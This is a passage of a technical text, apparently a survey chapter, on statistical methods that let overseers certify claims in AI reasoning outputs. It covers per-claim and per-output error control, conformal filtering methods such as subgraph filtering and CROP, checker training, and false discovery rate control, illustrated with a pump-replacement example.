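An overseer with labelled claims can start by controlling the per-claim error rate, which is the chance of certifying a given wrong claim. This rate is the easiest to control because it needs only one threshold, which the overseer can set without knowing how many claims an output contains or how many are wrong. Controlling it guarantees little about a whole output unless the overseer accepts a conclusion only when every claim in its support set passes.

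### Setting the threshold

The overseer runs the checker on past claims that experts judged wrong, and sets a threshold that few of their scores exceed. With the 199 wrong claims from the earlier example and a level α of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score among them, and the overseer certifies any new claim that scores higher. As with the p-values earlier, a new wrong claim that resembles the 199 then has a 5% chance of passing. This holds even for a checker that can't tell sound claims from wrong ones, but such a checker certifies only about 5% of the sound claims.

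Some checkers report a probability that each claim is wrong. Certifying every claim for which this is below 5% doesn't control the per-claim error rate, even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a checker gives 900 claims a 2% chance of being wrong and another 100 claims a 50% chance, and is right on average about both groups. Then 68 claims are wrong, and an overseer who certifies the first group passes 18 of the 68 wrong claims, or 26%. *E-valuator* (2025), which turns the scores of a checker for AI agents into statistical tests, includes a similar example for false alarms.

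*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) controls this kind of error for a model's answers to questions, limiting the chance of classifying a hallucination as truthful. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages between AI agents running an energy network, calibrates on sound claims instead, so its thresholds limit false alarms. It uses a separate calibration set for each of six classes of claim because scores are distributed differently in each class. An overseer could do the same with wrong claims, for example by separating misread documents from bad arithmetic. The 5% limit would then hold for each kind of error, but each kind would need at least 19 labelled wrong claims before any new claim could pass.

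Limiting each wrong claim's chance of passing to 5% still allows many outputs to contain an error. Lee and colleagues found about 12 wrong steps per reasoning trace. If a trace has 12 wrong claims and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The limit also doesn't control the share of certified claims that are wrong. In the earlier example, that share was either 0.1% or a third for the same checker, depending on how many claims were wrong to begin with.

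### Accepting a conclusion only if every claim passes

The plant either replaces the pump or keeps it, and the case for replacing it depends on claims 1 to 7 all being sound. For an all-or-nothing decision like this, a 5% threshold on each claim also limits the chance of accepting a flawed support set to 5%, however many claims it contains.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for product inspection. A buyer of upholstery fabric might require it to meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Under Berger's rule, the buyer tests each property at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The proof, written here for claims, takes three lines:

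1. A flawed support set contains at least one wrong claim. Call it claim j.
2. The overseer accepts the conclusion only if every claim passes, so claim j must pass.
3. Therefore P(accept) ≤ P(claim j passes) ≤ α.

The proof doesn't use the results for the other claims, so it holds however those results depend on each other. Statisticians call the method the intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to a 1982 paper by Berger. The null hypothesis is a union (claim 1 is wrong, or claim 2 is wrong, and so on), and the alternative is an intersection (all the claims are sound). *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the test needs no correction because the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the union wrongly.

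Berger also showed that the risk gets as high as α when one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. The equivalent for an overseer is a single subtle mistake in an otherwise excellent argument. Arguments with several flaws are usually easier to catch. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. The chance of wrongly passing both is α², or 0.25% when α is 5%.

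The third line of the proof may not hold if the threshold is calibrated on all the wrong claims pooled together, because pooling gives too much weight to arguments with many errors. Suppose 90 of 100 flawed support sets contain ten glaring errors each, which never pass, and the other 10 contain one subtle error each, which passes half the time. On average, 5 of the 910 wrong claims pass, or about 0.5%, but the overseer accepts 5 of the 100 flawed support sets, or 5%. A simple fix is to calibrate on one wrong claim from each flawed support set, such as the first. If the new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, the first wrong claim in a new flawed support set then passes at most 5% of the time, and the proof holds with that claim as claim j.

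The guarantee fails if the overseer may keep part of an output. Suppose all seven claims are wrong and the overseer keeps those that pass. The chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30% if they pass independently, and it can reach 35% if they don't. The second line of the proof no longer holds, because the overseer can keep an error even when claim j doesn't pass. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) draws the same distinction for companies that test a product change on several measures. A company must use a stricter level for each test if it needs only one success, but not if it needs every test to succeed.

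Retries cause a similar problem. If a model writes ten flawed arguments and the overseer accepts the first to pass, the chance that one gets through can be as high as 40% even if the ten results are independent.

### The cost in sound conclusions

Requiring every claim to pass makes the overseer reject many sound conclusions. If sound claims each pass 95% of the time, independently of one another, a support set of seven sound claims passes 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time, and a set of twenty passes 36% of the time. If the claims are dependent, the rate can be anywhere from 65% to 95% for seven claims and from 0% to 95% for twenty.

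To be sure of accepting at least 95% of sound support sets, however the errors on different claims depend on each other, the overseer has to split the 5% allowance for wrong rejections equally among the claims. Each sound claim must then pass 99.3% of the time in a set of seven claims, and 99.75% in a set of twenty.

It's hard to avoid this loss of power by combining the scores more cleverly. Berger used a theorem by Lehmann to show that, under somewhat restrictive conditions, the rule accepts good products at least as often as any other rule with the same α. This comparison covers only non-random rules where a better measurement never turns acceptance into rejection. The overseer could instead raise the level of each test, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions as a remedy for low power. But with a level of 10% for each claim, an argument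 with one subtle flaw could pass 10% of the time. A better checker or a shorter argument increases power without weakening the guarantee.

On difficult material, a checker may also be unable to pass 95% of sound claims while passing only 5% of wrong ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how many invalid mathematical solutions a checker rejects when it is allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. In their method, OSVerify, a language model proposes possible errors in a solution, then repeatedly judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if any error is confirmed.

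With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, OSVerify rejected 70% of invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems and 58% of invalid solutions to research-level problems. Having the model vote 16 times on the whole solution rejected only 38% of the Putnam solutions and 36% of the research-level ones. Training the model to judge proposed errors raised OSVerify's rejection rates to 90% and 62%, so 10% of invalid Putnam solutions and 38% of invalid research-level solutions still passed.

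These figures are for whole solutions, so the 5% loss covers all the steps together. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new solutions.

### How many accepted conclusions are flawed

The intersection-union test limits the chance of accepting a conclusion given that its support set is flawed. A manager reading an accepted recommendation wants to know the reverse, the chance that its support set is flawed given that the overseer accepted it. If a share π of support sets is flawed and the overseer accepts a share s of sound ones, this chance is at most

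πα / (πα + (1 − π)s).

With π = 30%, α = 5% and seven claims, this gives 0.015/(0.015 + 0.7 × 0.698) = 3.0%. With twenty claims, the result is 5.6%, because the overseer accepts fewer sound conclusions while the limit on flawed ones stays the same. The table assumes that sound claims pass 95% of the time independently and that flawed support sets pass 5% of the time.

| Claims in the support set | Sound sets accepted | Flawed among accepted, if 30% of all sets are flawed | Flawed among accepted, if 80% are flawed |
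|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | 3.0% | 22% |
| 20 | 36% | 5.6% | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% | 72% |

Longer arguments are also more likely to be flawed in the first place. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example, the last step of the calculation gives 1.1% for seven claims and 6.5% for twenty.

Nie, Ye and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate how much work a checker leaves for human experts. Suppose 10% of candidate solutions are valid and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of those. If it also rejects 70% of the invalid candidates, nearly three quarters of the solutions it passes are invalid, and experts must review about 3.8 solutions for each valid one they find.

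### Judging each step on sound premises

The intersection-union test needs a checker that can judge each claim separately, but earlier mistakes can mislead a checker that reads the whole argument. If the model misreads the operating log as 4,000 hours, the consumption it calculates from that figure looks correct to a checker that accepts the figure. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method designed to avoid this by judging each step using only premises it has already found sound.

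ARES starts from a set of given facts, such as the entries in the operating log. A language model estimates the probability that these facts entail the first claim, and ARES keeps the claim as a premise with that probability. It does the same for each later claim, adding whichever earlier claims it kept to the given facts. ARES repeats this process many times and scores each claim by the average probability that the retained premises entail it.

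If the misread running hours get a probability of 0.1, ARES keeps them as a premise in about a tenth of the runs. The consumption figure follows only in those runs, so it also scores about 0.1. ARES therefore gives low scores to inherited errors as well as original ones. This makes no difference to an all-or-nothing decision, because the original mistake is in the same support set.

The guarantee in the title concerns sampling error. For an argument with m derived claims, ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) runs bring every estimated score within ε of its long-run average with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten claims, 265 runs bring all the scores within 0.1 with at least 90% probability. But if the language model consistently misjudges a step, the score converges to the wrong value. You et al. also chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on labelled data, not to limit an error rate. An overseer who wants a 5%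 per-claim error rate could use the ARES scores, but would have to set the threshold using labelled wrong claims, as described above.

The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound claims.

| Dataset | ARES | Judging each claim on all earlier claims | Judging the whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (reasoning with modified steps) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
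| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes with an ingredient removed) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

ARES has a large advantage on ClaimTrees, where a removed rule makes one step fail and later steps inherit the error. Its score there stayed at 0.89 or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, it did about as well as the best alternative. You et al. attribute this to natural datasets having few inherited errors and not labelling all of them. With Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, ARES was clearly best only on ClaimTrees.

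On PRMBench, the share of sound claims that ARES passed and the share of unsound claims that it caught averaged 68%. The cost calculations above assume 95% for each. ARES came close to this on ClaimTrees, where the two shares averaged about 91.5%, but an overseer using it with a small model on less artificial reasoning would have to reject many more sound conclusions to keep α at 5%.

### Learning to check steps with few wrong acceptances

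A fixed threshold requires new claims to resemble the calibration claims, which is doubtful if the model changes its reasoning in response to the checker. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker that learns as it goes and must handle any sequence of arguments. For each argument, the checker predicts the first faulty step, if there is one, and then an expert reveals the answer. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. The theory assumes the checker starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which always agrees with the expert.

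Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is invalid, and the checker isn't told which. A checker that must never accept an invalid step has to reject each step until feedback shows that the step is valid, so it can wrongly reject all 999 valid steps. A checker that is allowed one soundness mistake (accepting an invalid step) can accept every step until it accepts the invalid one, and feedback then identifies that step. Allowing one wrong acceptance therefore cuts the worst-case total from 999 mistakes to 1.

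Balcan and colleagues find the best trade-off for any class of rules. They imagine an adversary who picks steps for the checker to judge and always says the correct answer is the opposite of the checker's, while keeping these correct answers consistent with at least one rule in the class. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension is the largest total number of mistakes the adversary can force on a checker limited to k soundness mistakes. They prove that some algorithm never makes more mistakes than this, and that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer.

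For a class of a million rules, the formula limits the total to 999,999 mistakes if k = 0, 1,413 if k = 1 and 181 if k = 2. How much a larger k helps depends on the class. For some classes, a checker that never accepts a wrong step already achieves the best possible total, while for one infinite class the total has no limit until k reaches a certain value.

The overseer can also assign a dollar cost to each kind of mistake. Suppose accepting a wrong step costs $50,000 and rejecting a sound one costs $1,000. If one of 1,000 possible steps is invalid, the strict checker can cost up to $999,000 by rejecting sound steps, so the overseer should risk the single $50,000 mistake. If one of 20 possible steps is invalid, the strict checker costs at most $19,000 and is the better choice.

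Balcan and colleagues then use the checker to improve the model's reasoning. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step argument correctly about once in a million attempts. Their system has the model retry each step until the checker accepts it, and answers "I don't know" after too many failures. The user sets a total error allowance ε, which the theorem divides between the two kinds of mistake in proportion to the maximum number of each that the checker can make. With ε = 10% and limits of 1 soundness mistake and 99 completeness mistakes, the system gives a wrong argument on at most 0.1% of problems. The remaining 9.9% is the limit on errors from rejecting correct steps, which can lead to "I don't know".

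The 0.1% is a share of all problems, so if the system answers only one in five, up to 0.5% of its answers could be wrong.

The checker also has to learn from arguments the model produces in response to the checker's own decisions. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where a model proposes a particular wrong step after the checker rejects a correct one. A perfect checker doesn't reject correct steps, so training data drawn only from its interactions with the model would contain no examples of this. An overseer who lets a model retry rejected steps should therefore collect some of the labelled claims from retries.

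## Controlling the chance that an output contains any error

Limiting each wrong claim's chance of passing protects an overseer who keeps whichever claims pass much less than one who accepts or rejects a whole argument. An overseer who wants to share part of an output and promise that the part contains no errors has to limit the per-output error rate directly, by using whole past outputs instead of single claims to set the threshold.

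### Counting failures on past outputs

The overseer first picks a candidate threshold and filters every calibration output with it. An output counts as one failure if at least one wrong claim survives, whether it has one surviving error or six. With n calibration outputs and a tolerated error rate α, the overseer may use a threshold if

(1 + failures)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this form. The overseer picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies the rule, because it keeps the most claims.

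With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine failures, because (1 + 9)/100 = 0.1. Suppose the checker gives each claim a risk score, where a higher score means the claim looks more likely to be wrong, and the overseer tries four thresholds:

| Keep claims with risk up to | Failures among 99 outputs | (1 + failures)/100 | Allowed at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
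| 0.4 | 10 | 11% | No |
| 0.5 | 21 | 22% | No |

The overseer uses 0.3. The proof that a new output then contains a surviving error at most 10% of the time has four steps:

1. Add the new output to the 99 calibration outputs, and consider the most lenient threshold at which at most 10 of these 100 outputs fail. Call it λ*. The overseer can't compute λ*, because the new output has no labels.
2. If the 100 outputs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so it fails at λ* at most 10% of the time.
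3. At the overseer's threshold, at most 9 of the 99 calibration outputs fail, so at most 10 of the 100 fail even if the new one does. The overseer's threshold is therefore no more lenient than λ*.
4. A stricter threshold can only remove claims. If the new output has no surviving errors at λ*, it has none at the overseer's threshold either.

The extra 1 in the rule allows for the possibility that the new output fails. The proof makes no assumption about how errors within an output depend on each other. Mohri and Hashimoto's recipe from the first section gives the same cut-off, because taking the 90th of 99 safe thresholds leaves nine outputs that fail.

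Small calibration sets leave some of the allowance unused. With 30 outputs and α = 5%, allowing no failures gives 1/31 = 3.2%, while allowing one gives 2/31 = 6.5%, which is over the limit. The overseer therefore can't allow any failures, and the single worst calibration output determines the threshold. As with single claims, a 5% limit needs at least 19 calibration examples before anything can pass.

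### Filtering claims one at a time

The methods below mostly differ in which claims they keep at a given threshold. In the earliest, Mohri and Hashimoto keep every claim whose score meets the threshold, regardless of whether the others are kept. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) states their guarantee as a limit of α on the chance that at least one kept claim is false, which is the per-output error rate.

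Their best scorer rated each claim by having GPT-4 write five other answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. They tested it on 50 GPT-4 outputs from each of three datasets. The filter raised the share of biographies without errors from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For search-engine questions and competition mathematics, it raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points, removing about a quarter of the claims from the search-engine answers and a tenth from the mathematics answers.

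Biographies suit this method because their facts don't depend on each other. In an argument, removing one claim can leave another without support. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show a solution to an algebra problem in which the filter removed one of two expressions for a slope but kept the next step, which sets the two expressions equal.

The filter can also keep errors inherited from earlier claims. Suppose it removes the misread 4,000 running hours but keeps the consumption calculated from them. If the calibration labels are based only on whether each claim's own step is correct, the overseer passes on a false number without violating the guarantee.

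### Requiring the premises of every kept claim

Rubin-Toles and colleagues solve both problems with a stricter definition of an error-free output. They call an ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ coherently factual if each claim yᵢ can be deduced from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted truths. In the pump example, the accepted truths would include the plant's logs.

The definition of coherent factuality leaves "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild. Which truths count as accepted also depends on the question. A solution can usually use the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational without proof, but not if the task is to prove it. The definition doesn't require relevance, so a correct digression counts as coherently factual.

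The method, which they call subgraph filtering, uses the reasoning graph to choose among ancestor-closed sets of claims:

1. Give each claim a risk score.
2. For each possible threshold, select the claims with risk at or below it.
3. Go through the selected claims in order, premises first, and remove any claim that has lost an ancestor.
4. On the calibration outputs, find the most lenient threshold that satisfies the failure rule, where a failure is a remaining set that is not coherently factual.
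5. Apply that threshold to the new output.

Suppose the checker gives these risk scores to the claims about the pump:

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At the threshold of 0.3, claims 4 and 10 fail. The method also removes claim 6, which depends on claim 4, and claim 7, which depends on claim 6. The plant receives claims 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, which give the pump's flow, power, running hours and consumption, but no recommendation.

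They prove that the kept claims are coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. This lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad, provided that the labels are for the sets the method actually returns. If the graphs are good and every output contains an error, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration outputs. With n = 99 and α = 10%, the probability is then between 90% and 91%, so the filter is barely stricter than it has to be.

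In tests on GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% factuality while keeping nearly 90%. Claim-by-claim filtering missed its targets under the stricter definition. A simpler repair filters claims one at a time and then deletes those with missing ancestors. Its outputs were coherent, but because the second deletion comes after calibration, it overshot the requested factuality and kept fewer claims than subgraph filtering at the same setting.

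Filtered solutions that stayed coherent also made better starting points for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The original solutions had an error rate of 28%.

| α used for filtering | Error rate after coherent filtering | Error rate after claim-by-claim filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
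| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

The gap is widest for the strictest filter, probably because it removes the most claims and so leaves the most arguments broken when it ignores the graph. The calibration set had only 50 examples, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

### Keeping the longest clean opening

Subgraph filtering needs a graph for every output, and long reasoning traces are hard to graph. Cheung and colleagues avoid the graph by keeping only a prefix of the trace, meaning every step up to some cutoff. Models normally state premises before drawing conclusions from them, so a prefix is normally ancestor-closed.

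Their method, CROP, reads the steps in order and stops at the first one whose risk is above the threshold λ. If Rₜ is the risk of step t, the number of steps kept is

M(λ) = the largest m such that R₁, …, Rₘ are all at most λ.

The loss is 1 if any of the first M(λ) steps is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only lengthen the prefix, and a longer prefix contains every error in the shorter one. Step 4 of the proof therefore holds, and the failure rule limits the chance of an error in the prefix to α.

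One of their examples shows why it helps to discard everything after a suspicious step. The task was to find the chance of drawing a water card from a collection that started with 90 cards, lost 8 and gained 14. The model left out the lost cards and calculated a total of 104 instead of 96. The checker gave this step a risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, but gave the wrong final answer a risk of 0.000, presumably because it followed correctly from the wrong total. A claim-by-claim filter with the same threshold would have kept the wrong answer. CROP kept only the two steps before the mistake, and a second model continued from there to the right answer.

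The drawback is that one doubtful side claim ends the prefix. In the pump example, CROP keeps only claims 1 to 3 at a threshold of 0.3, while subgraph filtering also keeps claims 5, 8 and 9, which don't depend on the doubtful claim 4.

The natural alternative to CROP is whole-trace abstention, which keeps either the entire trace or none of it. Cheung and colleagues calibrated both methods at α = 5% on arithmetic problems and on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. The last column below gives the average distance between where each method stopped and the correct stopping point, which is just before the first error or, if the trace has no errors, at its end.

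| Dataset | Method | Steps kept | Distance from the right stopping point, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whole-trace abstention | 95.8% | 4.5% |
| Arithmetic | CROP | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | Whole-trace abstention | 77.9% | 15.9% |
| GSM8K | CROP | 81.6% | 11.7% |

CROP does slightly better on both measures, but its confidence intervals on GSM8K are wide. These traces leave little room for improvement because they average about seven steps and only 5% of the steps are wrong. CROP should gain more on long traces with late errors, where whole-trace abstention discards many correct steps.

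The researchers also gave four small models the prefixes and asked them to finish the problems. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, the models did 1 to 5.5 percentage points better with the prefix than with the best alternative (the question alone, the full trace, or whole-trace abstention). In the other three, they did about 1 point worse.

These averages combine very different results. Among traces with a wrong answer and a labelled error, when CROP stopped before the error, repair accuracy was 20 to 22 points higher with the prefix than with the full trace. When the prefix included the error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone. A wrong step in a certified prefix can therefore make the next model less accurate than it would be with no prefix, which supports treating any error left in the prefix as a failure when the prefix is used for repair.

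### Stopping the model at the threshold

The methods described so far discard part of the output after the model finishes. Wang and colleagues instead apply the threshold during generation. The model adds claims one at a time, and after each addition a checker scores the whole set. If the score is above the threshold, generation stops, and the method returns the last set that was below it.

For this to work, the score must never fall as the set grows. If it could fall, the score might cross the threshold at claim 4 and drop back below it at claim 5, so the stopping point would no longer separate acceptable sets from unacceptable ones. Wang and colleagues use

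S(U) = B(U) + λ|U|,

where B(U) is a learned estimate of the risk that the set U contains an error, |U| is its number of claims, and λ is a penalty for each claim. (This λ is a different quantity from the threshold above.) B may fall when the model adds a claim, but S can't fall if λ is at least as large as the biggest drop in B per added claim. Nobody can compute that maximum over all possible inputs, so the researchers estimate it from the calibration data.

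They offer two targets, each to be met with probability at least 1 − α. The familiar no-false target is that the returned set contains no wrong claim. The no-miss target is that the set contains every correct claim. The goal is to return the largest set that meets the no-false target, or the smallest set that meets the no-miss target.

For the no-false target, the method calibrates only on outputs that contain a wrong claim. It scores the smallest ancestor-closed set that includes an error in each output, then sets the threshold so that only a share α of these scores fall below it. This is stricter than limiting the error rate over all outputs to α. If 30% of outputs contain an error and the method lets through an error in at most 10% of those, at most 3% of all outputs have a surviving error.

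The table shows the results at α = 10% on competition mathematics (MATH), GSM8K and general-knowledge questions.

| Dataset | No-false: outputs without errors | No-false: claims kept | No-miss: outputs with every correct claim | No-miss: claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% | 89.4% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| General knowledge | 89.9% | 25.3% | 90.0% | 10.3% |

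Both guarantees hold to within about a percentage point. The method discards about two thirds to three quarters of the claims under the no-false target, but at most about a tenth under the no-miss target, where the returned sets contain about 0.5 wrong claims on average. An overseer can't use the no-miss target to limit errors, but it suits a first pass before a more careful check, where losing a correct step would do more harm than letting a wrong one through.

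Stopping early also lets the model rethink at the doubtful step. With Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K questions, the inference-time method corrected 43% of the originally wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the originally right ones. Subgraph filtering after the fact corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the table, because the researchers judged these answers against reference answers obtained by randomised rethinking, which could be wrong.

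### Training a checker for the filter

All of these guarantees hold for any checker, so a better checker improves only the number of claims kept. Scoring claims by how often they reappear in alternative answers makes correct but unusual reasoning look risky. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a solution that used Vieta's formulas, a valid but less common way to work with the roots of an equation. All 12 claims in the solution were correct, but subgraph filtering with frequency scores removed them all because the model rarely used this method in its other attempts.

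They train a checker to keep as many correct claims as possible after subgraph filtering. Ordinary training adjusts a checker by measuring how a tiny change in its scores affects the result. This doesn't work with the original filter, because a tiny change usually leaves every decision the same. During training, they therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth one. A claim with risk r, for example, passes a threshold τ to the degree

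1/(1 + e^−(τ − r)/T),

which is near 1 when r is well below τ and near 0 when it is well above. As the setting T shrinks towards zero, this approaches the original rule. Similar replacements handle the removal of claims with missing ancestors, the calibration and the final choice of a set. After training, the researchers put the checker back into the original filter with its yes-or-no decisions, so the original guarantee applies.

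With the trained checker, the filter kept 9 of the 12 claims in the Vieta solution. Across 202 competition problems, it met its targets at α between 5% and 8% while keeping 60% to 105% more claims than with frequency scores. The largest gain, 141%, came at α = 3%, where it kept 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73. But at that setting it missed its target by less than half a percentage point, and at 1% and 2% it removed every claim. On a second dataset with shorter arguments, the filter kept more claims with frequency scores at some settings.

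Even 1.76 claims is only about a quarter of the average solution, which has 7.3 claims. In this dataset, 81% of solutions had no errors before filtering. Raising that to about 97% meant discarding three quarters of all claims, most of them correct, because the threshold that catches errors in a few solutions applies to all of them.

Standard measures of a checker's accuracy are a poor guide to how many claims it will keep. When Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the same information to tell correct claims from wrong ones, the filter kept almost nothing at strict settings. Cheung and colleagues found that checkers better at ranking wrong steps above sound ones sometimes produced shorter prefixes. A single false alarm on an early step barely affects the ranking but ends the prefix. Larger checkers are not reliably better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is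 Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim performed about as well as a language model that needed roughly 30 times as much computation. An overseer should therefore compare checkers by running the whole filter at the intended α and counting the correct claims that survive.

### Empty outputs count as successes

An output with no claims contains no wrong claims, so every method that promises error-free outputs counts an empty one as a success. The share of error-free outputs is

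P(error-free) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(error-free, given not empty).

Suppose the filter empties half of all outputs, and 90% of all outputs are error-free, counting the empty ones. The 10% with an error are all in the non-empty half, so 20% of the outputs that a user can read contain an error (0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2). In general, the share of non-empty outputs with an error can be as high as α divided by the share of outputs that are not empty.

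| Outputs that are not empty | Highest possible share with an error among them, at α = 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

In the last row, every output that reaches a user could contain an error without violating the guarantee. Real filters usually do much better, because a decent checker removes wrong claims more often than correct ones. But the error rate among the outputs users see can still be well above α.

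*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured this with GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia for evidence and then answered questions. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. An output counts as error-free if the model itself judges that the evidence supports every remaining claim. The last column is the product of the two before it.

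| Target | Non-empty outputs | Error-free among non-empty | Non-empty and error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 62% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 43% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 15% |

The filter met its 90% target, with about 92% of all outputs error-free. But 15.5% of the non-empty outputs still contained an unsupported claim, and 11% did even at the 95% target.

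The last column shows that stricter filters did not give users more good answers. A filter can fix an output by removing its one wrong claim and leaving the rest, but here it emptied more good outputs than it fixed. At the 95% target, the share of questions with a non-empty, error-free answer fell from 65% to 15%. The filter made the remaining answers more reliable mostly by withholding answers.

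Part of the drop at 95% comes from the small calibration set. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time, which allows two failures at the 90% target and none at 95%. A larger set would allow a slightly more lenient threshold. The 95% target emptied fewer outputs on their other two datasets. It left 36% and 51% of GPT-6 Luna's outputs non-empty, and about 95% of those were error-free.

The problem isn't specific to one search method or model. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two older models on the same three datasets and describes two settings where only 78% and 72% of non-empty outputs were fully supported. The problem can almost disappear on easier material with a good checker. At α = 5%, none of CROP's prefixes were empty for arithmetic and 6.4% were empty for GSM8K, so the limit on the error rate among non-empty GSM8K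 prefixes rises only from 5% to about 5.3%.

Counting empty outputs as failures would not solve this, because it breaks the proof. Tightening the threshold could then turn a success into a failure by removing the last claim, but step 4 depends on this never happening. For some questions there may also be no threshold that leaves a non-empty output without errors. Chen and colleagues instead propose reporting two figures that the promise does not cover, the share of outputs that are not empty and the share of those that are error-free. An overseer who needs at most 10% of readable outputs to contain an error should check the second figure on labelled outputs that were not used in calibration.

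### Error-free outputs without an answer

A non-empty output can also be useless. The six claims about the pump that survive subgraph filtering may all be correct and still leave out whether the plant should replace it. The conclusion is especially easy to lose because it has the largest support set, and a high risk score on any claim in that set removes it. With CROP, any prefix that stops early omits the final answer.

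At α = 10%, Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that 64% of error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. Claim-by-claim filtering had the same rate, so requiring that every kept claim's premises also be kept did not lower it. If 90% of outputs were error-free, about 58% of all outputs were error-free and had a correct final answer. Before filtering, 72% of the solutions were correct.

Chen and colleagues measure this loss by checking whether the remaining claims contain enough correct information to recover the answer. Because an output may have lacked this information before filtering, they also calculate the figure for only the outputs that had it. A low value on this second measure means the filter is removing information users need, so a better checker or a more lenient α would help. If only the first measure is low, the model that wrote the answers probably left out the information,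 which no filter can add.

How much this matters depends on who receives the output. An engineer who gets claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 can work out the missing energy figure and finish the calculation. Those claims don't help a manager who only needs to know whether to buy a pump. For that decision, the all-or-nothing test in the previous section gives enough protection without a filter.

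## Controlling the share of wrong claims

Long outputs nearly always contain an error somewhere, so an overseer who promises no errors has to discard much of the text. To keep 100 claims free of errors 90% of the time, each kept claim can have only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, if errors are independent. If the overseer instead promises that at most 10% of the kept claims are wrong on average, each can have a 10% chance of being wrong. Rehman and Yeh tested a filter that makes the strict promise. At a 95% target, it removed every claim from more than four in five answers to search-engine queries.

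Benjamini and Hochberg were thinking of uses where a few mistakes do little damage. One is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden follow-up testing. Another is comparing a new treatment with an old one on many measures, where the overall verdict can still be right even if a few comparisons are wrong. They consider the familywise rate important when a single wrong inference is likely to make the conclusion wrong. The case for replacing the pump meets that condition, but a list of separate facts about the pump is more like the list of chemicals.

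### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The overseer needs a p-value for each of the m claims and chooses a limit q for the FDR. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and call it k.
4. Certify the k claims with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a checker calibrated on 999 wrong claims gives the ten pump claims the p-values below, and q is 10%.

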